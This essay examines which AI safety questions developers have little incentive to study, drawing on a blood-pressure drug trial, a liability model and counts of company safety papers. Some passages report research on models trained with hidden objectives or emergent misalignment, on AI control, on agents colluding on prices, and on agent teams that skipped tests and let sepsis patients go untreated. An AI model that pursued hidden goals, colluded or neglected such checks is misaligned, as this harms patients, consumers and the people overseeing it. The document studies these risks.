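# Safety questions that AI companies have little reason to study

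## Why a company studies its own product first

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Governments, universities and charities pay for some of this work, but much of the research that other researchers cite comes from developers, the companies that train AI models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five large AI companies with six leading American universities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received far more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the universities did.

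A developer has good reasons to study the models it sells. Other questions may matter as much to the public even though no single developer has a reason to fund research on them. Many of these questions concern agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. An agent acts for a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. Two agents that deal with each other online may have different principals and come from different developers, and a developer learns little about how the two will interact by testing only its own agent.

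The difficulty is older than AI. Medicine has a well-documented case of it.

### The blood pressure trial

Drug makers test their own drugs, mainly to show regulators that a drug works and is safe enough to sell. Whether a new drug beats an old, cheap one is a separate question, and the new drug's maker can only lose sales if the answer is no. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American doctors were moving away from diuretics, old pills that lower blood pressure by making the body shed salt and water, and towards newer drugs. *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* (Ashton, Khan and colleagues, 2007) reports that at a veterans' hospital in Houston, 90 days of a common diuretic cost $0.63, while 90 days of amlodipine, one of the newer drugs, cost $63.54. At such low prices, a maker of diuretics could hardly hope to earn back the cost of a large trial.

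The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, ran the comparison instead. NHLBI's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)* describes a study that began in 1994, lasted eight years and enrolled more than 42,000 people aged 55 and over at more than 600 clinics. Each participant had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to the diuretic chlorthalidone or one of three newer drugs, and neither patients nor researchers knew who was taking which drug. Ashton and colleagues put the cost at $102 million, while a New York Times report, summarised in KFF Health News' *Use of Low-Cost Diuretics To Treat High Blood Pressure Did Not Increase*, put it at $130 million. According to The American Prospect, a political magazine, Pfizer contributed $40 million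 to have its drug Cardura included, presumably because it expected Cardura to do well.

Patients on Cardura were more than twice as likely as those on the diuretic to need hospital treatment for heart failure, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. The other two newer drugs did about as well as the diuretic on the main outcome, which was fatal coronary heart disease or a non-fatal heart attack. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension*, a later follow-up, gives six-year rates of 11.3 to 11.5 per 100 people for all three groups. The diuretic did better on some other outcomes. Over six years, 10.2% of the patients who started on amlodipine developed heart failure, against 7.7% of those who started on the diuretic. When the results appeared in December 2002, the researchers recommended that most patients start on a diuretic.

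Most doctors did not follow it. *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010* (Kent, Shimbo and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier studies that found a 5–10% increase in patients starting on this class of diuretic after the trial and the treatment guidelines that drew on it. In the paper's own data, from the US public insurance programme for older people, the share of new patients starting on it fell from 19.2% in 2007 to 17.9% in 2010. In 2006 the NHLBI announced a further $3.7 million effort to bring the findings into practice. Sending educators to talk to doctors helped a little. I.M. Matters (2010), a publication for American internists, reported that prescriptions rose 8.7% in counties where educators were active and 3.9% in the others.

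Marketing explains part of the slow uptake. Ashton and colleagues record that a few weeks after the results came out, a drug company's representative was giving trainee doctors at the Houston hospital a talk on amlodipine. The hospital's medical section responded by banning representatives from its clinic. Curt Furberg, the first chair of the trial's steering committee, said that the industry "ganged up and attacked" the study. But there were also respectable reasons for doubt. John Flack, a professor of medicine who had consulted for drug companies, called the trial's question outdated for most clinical practice. The newer drugs also became cheaper, and Kent and colleagues note that later trials found no substantial differences between the main classes. The trial shows that publicly funded research can answer a question no company had reason to study. It also suggests that nobody may then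 promote the answer, since nobody employs a sales force for a pill that costs less than a cent a day.

### What a safety study is worth to the company that pays for it

A company can gain from a safety study in four ways. It may avoid paying damages, improve its reputation, comply with rules, or end up with a more useful product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses the last three to judge which research AI companies have reason to do. This report lists damages separately because they are the main way that harm to other people costs the company money. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* explains that a firm that must pay damages equal to the harm it causes has a financial reason to make its product safer.

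The company's gain can be written as a short sum:

gain = a·s·H + r + u

H is the harm, in dollars, that the study would prevent. The share of that harm involving the company's own system is s, and a is the chance that somebody traces this share to the company and makes it pay. The company can therefore expect to gain a·s·H from preventing attributable harm, meaning harm that a victim, a court or a regulator can trace to one developer. The gains in reputation and usefulness are r and u. If a regulator requires a test before a product goes on sale, the company runs the test whatever the sum is, because it can't sell the product otherwise.

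In an invented example, a study costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm. In one version, a single developer's product causes all of the harm (s = 1), and the developer has an even chance of having to pay for it (a = 0.5). The liability term is 0.5 × 1 × $200 million, or $100 million, so the study is an easy decision. In the other version, the harm arises from dealings among five developers' agents. Each developer's share is a fifth (s = 0.2), and the chance of having to pay falls to one in ten (a = 0.1) because it is harder to trace who caused what. The term is now 0.1 × 0.2 × $200 million, or $4 million. A developer that paid for the study alone would lose $6 million unless reputation and usefulness made up the difference, even though society would gain the same $200 million as in the first version.

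The study fails to pay for itself only when both changes apply. If the company's share fell to a fifth but the chance of paying stayed at one half, the avoided liability would be $20 million, which is still more than the study costs. The same is true if the chance fell to one in ten but one company remained responsible for everything. When both changes apply, the five developers could split the bill, each paying $2 million to avoid $4 million of liability. But they would have to agree on this first, and each would gain more if the other four paid.

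The sum is a simplification, and its weakest point is H. A company commissions a study because it does not know how large the harm is, so it has to guess H. It can easily guess zero for a kind of harm that nobody has seen yet.

### Five ways a question falls outside a company's interest

**Unclear blame.** Suppose one developer's agent buys for a small firm, another developer's agent sells for a wholesaler, and the two reach a deal that ruins the small firm even though each followed its instructions. Each developer can blame the other, and both can blame the principals who gave the instructions, so a is small in the formula. Chemical makers have long been in a similar position, because a person who develops cancer decades after an exposure often cannot trace it to a single substance.

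**Harm to outsiders.** Unlike customers, bystanders harmed by a product can't respond by no longer buying it. Economists call such harm an externality. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) argues that firms whose activities do invisible and costly harm to others are disinclined to document it, and that American environmental law mostly fails to make them do so. r, u and the liability term may all be small if the victims also find it hard to sue.

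**Answers that help rivals equally.** Once a company publishes a safety finding, its competitors can use it for free. Wagner lists this among the reasons firms do not produce such information. The company alone has paid for the finding, but it gains no lead if every firm benefits equally. The diuretic makers were in this position, since good news about the pill would have helped every firm that made it. A developer can keep its findings secret, but then other developers' systems stay as dangerous as before.

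**Companies have limited access to each other's systems.** A drug maker can buy a competitor's pill to compare with its own. An AI developer can pay to use a rival's model and learn something from it, but it sees only the answers. Strauss and colleagues list information that only a company holds about its own systems: usage logs, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust the model, and internal test results. They write about independent researchers, but competitors lack this information too and would probably be less welcome to ask for it.

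A study may find that the product is dangerous. That can reduce sales, bring new regulation, and give a plaintiff's lawyer the evidence to win a case. Here the formula needs an additional, negative term because of how the law treats what a company knows.

### How knowing of a danger can raise liability

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product hurts someone. The defect may be in how the firm made the individual item, in the design, or in the warnings. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that the firm was careless. An article from the Cato Institute gives the classic example of a bottle of Coke that explodes in a customer's hand. Under the traditional rules, the customer could recover damages unless somebody else had shaken the bottle first.

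Negligence does depend on carelessness. A company is negligent if it fails to take the care that a reasonable company would take. American lawyers often express this with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand: a party is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Liability therefore depends heavily on what a company knew or should have foreseen, and California's lawsuit of November 2026 against OpenAI rests on the claim that an attack by the company's agents was foreseeable. An internal study that estimates the danger provides two of the three numbers in Hand's formula, the probability and the loss. If the company then does nothing, its own files help to prove the case against it, and a jury that thinks it ignored a known danger may add punitive damages.

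The victim, meanwhile, has to prove that the product caused the injury. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that in toxic substance cases these rules together reward firms for not doing research. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research that would establish causation. If it does none, victims and government programmes are unlikely to fill the gap, and the firm will generally escape liability. Research that finds a long-term hazard produces evidence against the firm. According to Wagner, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals then in commerce.

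In another invented example, one company's product will do $200 million of harm. Nobody has studied the harm, and the company has a one in ten chance of having to pay for it, so its expected liability is $20 million. A study would show how to prevent half the harm, but it would also raise the chance of paying for the remaining $100 million to one half, which brings expected liability to $50 million. The study would spare the public $100 million of harm and leave the company $30 million worse off, not counting the cost of the study itself.

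Wagner's argument has limits, some of which she states herself. It applies to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. When an injury follows at once, or is so unusual that it points to one product, victims can prove causation without the company's help, and staying ignorant protects the company much less. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) also cites a study in which low to moderate levels of expected liability encouraged research and development, and only very high levels discouraged it. That finding is compatible with Wagner's argument, since research and development covers far more than the search for hidden dangers. Together they suggest that an AI developer has good reason to look for failures that will be obvious and traceable, and much less reason to look for slow or diffuse ones. Strauss and colleagues add that sharing usage data with outsiders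 may expose a company to liability, so they propose legal protection for companies that share it.

### Undone science

Sociologists call research neglected in this way "undone science". In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the term for areas of research that social movements or other civil society groups consider potentially valuable to the public but that remain "unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored". Their explanation is broader than corporate profit. Research is expensive and elites set the priorities of both public and private funders, so knowledge tends to follow the interests and assumptions of privileged groups. They call this "only a tendency", since funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and some projects need little money.

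One of their four cases concerns chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. American and Canadian regulators looked for harmful substances one at a time. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the two countries, wanted to treat the whole class as suspect, because there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of substances and by-products, and they mixed in ways nobody could predict. Nobody could test them all, and Frickel and colleagues call such work "undoable". AI has a similar problem. Testing twenty agents separately takes twenty tests, but testing every pair takes 190, and larger groups and new versions would add more.

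In another case, people living beside chemical plants in Louisiana collected air samples with cheap devices called buckets. In the town of Norco, their readings prompted Shell to begin its own extensive monitoring programme. The residents were worried about short peaks in pollution when a plant flared or had an accident, but Shell measured long-term averages, as official standards do, and so left their question unanswered.

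The other two cases are not simply about companies against the public. Breast cancer campaigners in Britain disagreed about whether environmental causes deserved more study, so what counts as undone research depends partly on who is asked. In interviews with 41 American researchers, some said they avoided certain experiments because they feared animal rights activists, and alcohol researchers described trials of controlled drinking as politically taboo. Universities and public funders can neglect questions too, so they won't necessarily study the ones that companies neglect.

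### Founders' and employees' values

The main objection to this argument is that some people who run companies care about more than profit. Delaney and colleagues note in a footnote that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were each founded with reducing large-scale AI risks as an important motive, and that the values of leaders and employees may lead to more safety research than one would predict from corporate incentives. They left values out of their analysis because it is unclear which research topics people with such values would favour, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

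The first reason seems stronger. A founder who fears catastrophe may spend generously on safety and still spend it all on the company's own models, which its staff know best and can change. Values would then explain how much the company spends on safety better than they explain what it studies. Values are also hard to separate from incentives. A good safety record helps a company recruit, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so research that employees want for moral reasons is also reflected in r.

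Some evidence could still distinguish the two. The most persuasive would be a developer funding work, year after year, on a question where it could expect little blame, no better product and little publicity. Voluntarily publishing a result that damaged its own product would also count, but less, because candour can improve its reputation. It would also help to know what happens to such work when money is short or a competitor pulls ahead. Strauss and colleagues report that companies now do less research on problems that arise once a model is in use, such as bias, and that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. They attribute the companies' priorities to business incentives. They may be right, but employees who worry mostly about catastrophic risks could also have moved the research in that direction.

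## What AI companies publish on safety and what they leave out

Published papers are the easiest evidence to find of what a company studies, and several groups of researchers have counted them. All the groups found that companies write mostly about training and testing their own models. Their other results differ, largely because they defined safety differently and searched in different places.

### Eighty papers from three companies

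Delaney and colleagues collected research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks through misuse or accident. They read through the companies' websites by hand. They also used a program to search a preprint server, where researchers post papers before a journal accepts them, for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. After dropping irrelevant papers, they had 80, and they put each one in the best-fitting of 11 areas. They had drawn up the list of areas from earlier research agendas and expert advice, so an area could end up with no papers.

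| Area | Aim of the research | Papers | Share | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Help people judge and correct AI outputs that are hard to assess | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | Work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
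| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather money or influence | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honesty | Make a model report what it has learned accurately | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe for reasons people can state or prove | 2 | 3% | Continued neglect |
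| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Misaligned test models | Make a model misbehave on purpose in order to study it | 1 | 1% | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Continued neglect |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if its aims are bad | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

Human feedback leads, which fits the companies' incentives. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so a company that improves the technique gets a better product. Incentives explain the interpretability work less well, since few customers notice it. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers (the total is 17 in one passage of the study and 19 elsewhere), and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and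 values may be the cause. If so, values can influence what a company studies as well as how much it spends.

The study covers only part of what people mean by AI safety. It leaves out ways of correcting systems already in use, technical tools for regulators, and efforts to make the rest of society more resilient. It therefore can't show whether companies neglect any of these.

### What the search missed

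The first version of the study counted only 61 papers because a fault in the code had dropped relevant ones. Delaney and colleagues issued the corrected count of 80 in September 2024. In *IAPS*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) introduced the study and called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented that the search had also missed about half of the company's work in his field, and listed five papers and two blog posts.

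Delaney replied that neither search had found the papers, and that adding them by hand would treat companies inconsistently. But what the study counted already depended partly on how companies labelled their work. It included Anthropic's informal research updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out Google DeepMind's blog posts, which Conmy thought were of comparable standard. Conmy also objected that the human feedback category took in almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned aligning something. Some of the 39% may therefore be ordinary product research.

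Including Conmy's five papers would raise interpretability only from 24% to 28% of the total. The count of zero for multi-agent safety depends more on which papers are included. Delaney and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent research. Its researchers had also built Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing tendencies such as cooperation. Delaney and colleagues left such work out of their count because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website had no link to the paper, or the title lacked the right words. They cite four such papers from the period they studied. Counting all four as safety research would give multi-agent safety about 5% of the papers, more than honesty or power-seeking. Whether they should count is debatable, since the team did not describe its work in terms of safety.

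### A wider count that includes universities

Strauss and colleagues made a broader comparison of companies with universities. They added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and included research on products already in use. The papers they examined date from January 2020 to March 2025.

"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" analyzes 1,178 papers on the safety or reliability of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Of these, 383 came from companies and 795 from universities. To find them, the researchers searched an open database of research for terms such as "language model" and added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. They then selected papers with at least one of about two dozen words, including "safety", "bias" and "trust", and asked an OpenAI model whether each of these really concerned safety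 or reliability. For most of the analysis, they divided the credit for a paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper.

A separate search covered papers on high-risk uses and problems: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, copyright, factual errors, influence on users' behaviour, and disclosure. By the divided count, these made up 67 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). Most of the papers in those totals have nothing to do with safety. The largest differences were on particular subjects. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies only 8, although universities published just over twice as many papers overall. Still, 6% is a small share, and it gives little reason to think that universities were making up for what the companies left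 out.

The search depended on a few words in titles and abstracts. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a paper on patients and diagnosis could be missed. A paper counted as financial if it contained "finance" or "financial", even if it was only about training a model to read company accounts. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones as safety research. The true share of company research on harm in these settings could therefore be lower than 4%, or higher if the search missed many papers.

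The citation figures leave out roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, because the paper's database entry was incomplete. Including them would raise OpenAI's total in the study, 17,709, by almost three quarters and strengthen the finding that companies dominate the citations.

### Did fear of catastrophe change what companies study?

Besides business incentives, Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choice of subjects to "x-risk" ideology, the concern that AI could lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. They argue that people with this concern see the model itself as the source of danger, because it might come to act on its own, so they study the model and neglect how people use it. In their account, the idea spread from philosophy into the companies, and later into university centres at Berkeley and Stanford.

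Counting papers can't show whether companies choose safety topics out of fear of catastrophe or under commercial pressure, because both would lead to much the same research. A company that wants a reliable product also has reason to study its model. Fear of catastrophe could explain why companies now publish less on bias, but it doesn't explain well why they publish so little on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues took their research areas from existing agendas, several of them by people who worry about large-scale AI risks, and one explicitly about threats to human existence. People with these fears were asking for research on multi-agent safety and safety by design, but companies still published little on either.

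### Two counts from 2026

Newer counts cover the whole field instead of a few institutions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300). Of the 2,182 safety papers in the whole period, 94% relied on automated scores. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black communities.

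Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Each paper could belong to only one class, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper on racial discrimination would normally count as ethics, however dangerous the discrimination was. Silva acknowledges that the definitions were the main design decision, but argues that the separation is the problem, because developers and governments now act mostly on what they call safety. The study has no separate figures for companies, so it doesn't show who is responsible for what the field neglects.

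Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, ran a keyword search of conference papers and of the technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers released with their models from 2022 to 2025. These documents included system cards, in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The developers wrote about discrimination and hate speech from the start, and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years. They wrote very little about addiction to chatbots or about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because an AI does the work. Academic researchers did not fill this gap, as only ten of some 18,000 conference papers in 2025 concerned effects on users' thinking or mental health.

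The two studies drew on many of the same conferences, but safety made up about 12% of the 2025 papers in one and 6.4% in the other. Chalkidis and Søgaard used a broader definition of safety, which included hate speech and false information. Readers need to know which definition a study used to interpret its figure for safety's share of the field.

In the count by Strauss and colleagues, companies seemed to have stopped studying bias, while Chalkidis and Søgaard found the subject throughout the developers' documents. System cards also help to explain this difference, because Strauss and colleagues excluded them. A developer that tests every new model for bias and reports the results in system cards can regularly work on the problem without publishing a paper. Chalkidis and Søgaard, however, counted any discussion of a subject as attention to it, whether or not the developer did anything about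 it.

They also suggest why some subjects get so little attention, though they admit that their list rests heavily on their own perception. The first reasons they give are regulation and commercial interest. Harms that show up in a single piece of text are also easier to detect than harms that develop over months of use, and researchers who need to publish prefer problems they can make quick progress on. They also think that companies have captured academic research, because universities lack computing power and lose staff to industry, and so end up studying whatever the companies build. If that is right, university research is a weaker check on the companies than its volume suggests.

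### How the 2024 forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues based the forecast in the table on an analysis of incentives. They thought that three areas would remain unattractive to companies: misaligned test models, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

Delaney and colleagues were wrong about test models, which researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can see whether safety techniques detect or cure the problem. They expected companies to worry that such work would alarm the public, encourage regulation and make the company look negligent if a product later failed in the same way. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*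 (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to give bad advice on a narrow subject and studied why the models then misbehaved on others.

The forecast allowed for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered this approach and might continue it against their incentives, but not for OpenAI. The research was probably more useful to developers than the forecast assumed. Training can also go wrong by accident, and a developer that knows how a model becomes misaligned has a better chance of fixing its own product. The legal risk may also be small, because a fault that researchers deliberately put into a test model is not a fault in a product the company sells. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had also pointed out that companies would gain an argument against regulation if researchers tried to make misaligned models and found it difficult.

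The prediction on multi-agent safety was more accurate, at least at first. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as companies sold more agents, but thought that uncertainty about who was to blame when something went wrong would continue to discourage research. They also noted that developers might have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns. Strauss and colleagues, whose data run eight months longer, to March 2025, still described research on the safety of agents as notably absent. The category is no longer empty, because Anthropic has since run experiments in which agents deal with one another.

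Safety by design is harder to judge after two years, because the research is slow and speculative, and some of it would require a different way of building AI. Much of it may happen outside the companies whatever they decide, since a British government agency has put £59 million into one branch.

The count included no papers on control, and the same commenter observed that control had few obvious commercial attractions. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. In January 2025, Anthropic gave control its own heading in a list of research it would like to see. Companies may therefore take up a question they have ignored once somebody else produces a convincing first result, provided that the answer helps them with their own models.

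### The companies' research agendas

A research agenda is a published list of the questions an organisation intends to study or wants others to study. The most relevant one here is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. They divide its severe risks into four kinds:

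- misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm
- misalignment, in which an AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend
- mistakes, in which an AI does harm without knowing it
- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The rest of the paper focuses on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks, arguing that the category is large, that each risk may need its own solution, and that a developer can do little about problems that require new norms or institutions. Harmful interactions between different companies' agents are among the risks they exclude.

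Their reasons are partly sensible, since no developer can write the rules for a whole market. But writing good rules first requires experiments to find out how the agents behave, and developers have the models, computing power and staff to run them.

Anthropic wrote its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) for outside researchers. It mainly covers testing models for dangerous abilities and bad aims, understanding how they reason, controlling them, supervising them on work that people find hard to check, and making them resistant to attack. A researcher could study nearly all of this with one company's model. A short entry near the end covers governance within groups of agents. OpenAI's *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) names social disruption as a danger alongside misuse and misaligned AI, but most of the methods it describes are ways for OpenAI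 to test, release and control its own systems.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous abilities would lead them to add safeguards or stop. According to Silva, these mostly cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use. A company needs tests for each danger it has promised in its framework to watch, and those tests influence which studies other researchers can get funded and published.

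### How experts rank the risks

Judging whether these agendas leave out anything important requires a view of which risks are serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

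Five risks came out as most severe if nobody takes new measures against them. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were almost identical:

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
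| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Developers' research covers dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks well. It also covers some questions about false information, because developers want their chatbots to be accurate. Developers give much less attention to competition and the concentration of power, the two topics that concern their own position. A company that studied them seriously might conclude that it should slow down, or that it had become too powerful.

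A technical team may not be the right group to study concentrated power and inequality. Saeri and colleagues argue that these risks arise from the structure of markets, and that competition policy and labour protections suit them better than safeguards inside a model. The experts still assigned the most responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable.

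The ranking partly supports Chalkidis and Søgaard. The experts ranked overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, only 20th in severity, but it came eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about. Deaths and financial losses are easier to imagine for a cyberattack than for a gradual change in how people think.

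The probabilities deserve caution because the panelists may be more worried than other experts. They were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Earlier research has also found that specialists give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Only nine of the 227 panelists who stated their type of employer worked for a leading AI company, so the ranking mostly reflects what outsiders think developers should worry about.

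### Research that companies keep to themselves

All the counts are limited because nobody outside a company knows how much research it does without publishing. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for keeping safety research private. Publishing may help competitors, because many techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. It may also help foreign governments or people who want to defeat the safeguards. Researchers may also not want the trouble of writing a paper.

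These reasons apply more to some areas than to others, so unpublished work can distort how a company's safety research appears to be divided, as well as how much it appears to do. Companies have little to fear from publishing on interpretability, whereas attackers may learn from a robustness paper which defences they face. If a company completed 20 projects in each area but published 18 on interpretability and only 6 on robustness, someone counting its papers would think it had done three times as much work on interpretability.

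Secrecy may also be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found that most of the institutions they followed published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and that the fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back research to protect its competitive position, and add that it had also changed from a pure research laboratory into one that develops a product, the Gemini models. If a company publishes fewer safety papers during such a period, it may only be because it is publishing less of everything.

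Secrecy is probably less of a reason for the shortage of published work on multi-agent safety. Research on how agents from different companies can interact safely gives a rival little advantage, and it is most useful when every developer knows the results. A company that had done much of this research would therefore have good reason to publish it.

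## Agents from different companies dealing with one another

AI companies study groups of agents when a single customer runs all of them. A firm that uses nine agents to write a program has bought a product, and it will complain to the developer if they work badly together. But when a traveller's agent from one developer bargains with a hotel's agent from another, neither developer is selling the bargaining as a product, so neither has much commercial reason to study it.

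Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, divided the ways in which groups of agents fail into three:

- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to reach it. The researchers trained one copy of an OpenAI model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for copies without this training.
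- Conflict, in which agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be. In tests where agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.
- Collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Many German petrol stations began using price-setting algorithms in 2017, and margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents.

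The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, or be unable to make promises that others can trust. Competition may favour aggressive agents. Small changes can spread through a network, and agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops. A group may also have abilities or goals that none of its members has, and attackers have more ways to exploit a group than to exploit a single agent.

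Hammond and colleagues had a simpler explanation than incentives for why so few people studied this. Groups of advanced agents were still rare, and researchers had not yet made even single agents safe. Both reasons were plausible in early 2025, though the first has weakened as companies have sold more agents. Some employees of AI developers were interested in the subject, since seven of the report's 44 authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation and one listed Anthropic.

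### Teams with one owner

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of group of AI agents that customers buy. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and an Anthropic fellowship programme funded the study. The study used five versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and compared a single agent with a team of nine copies, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

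One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The result showed how the agents weighed patients' lives against money.

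Teams made the more dangerous choice and caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On another task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

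Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation for the news recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change anyone's work.

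An owner can easily appoint a safety lead. Strangers' agents have no common owner to appoint one.

### A separate agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to testing agents that are strangers to one another. They built 77 scenarios in which several people wanted the same limited resource, and compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported this study too, but the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen as well as Claude.

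The separate agents usually did worse. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the four settings. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
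|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

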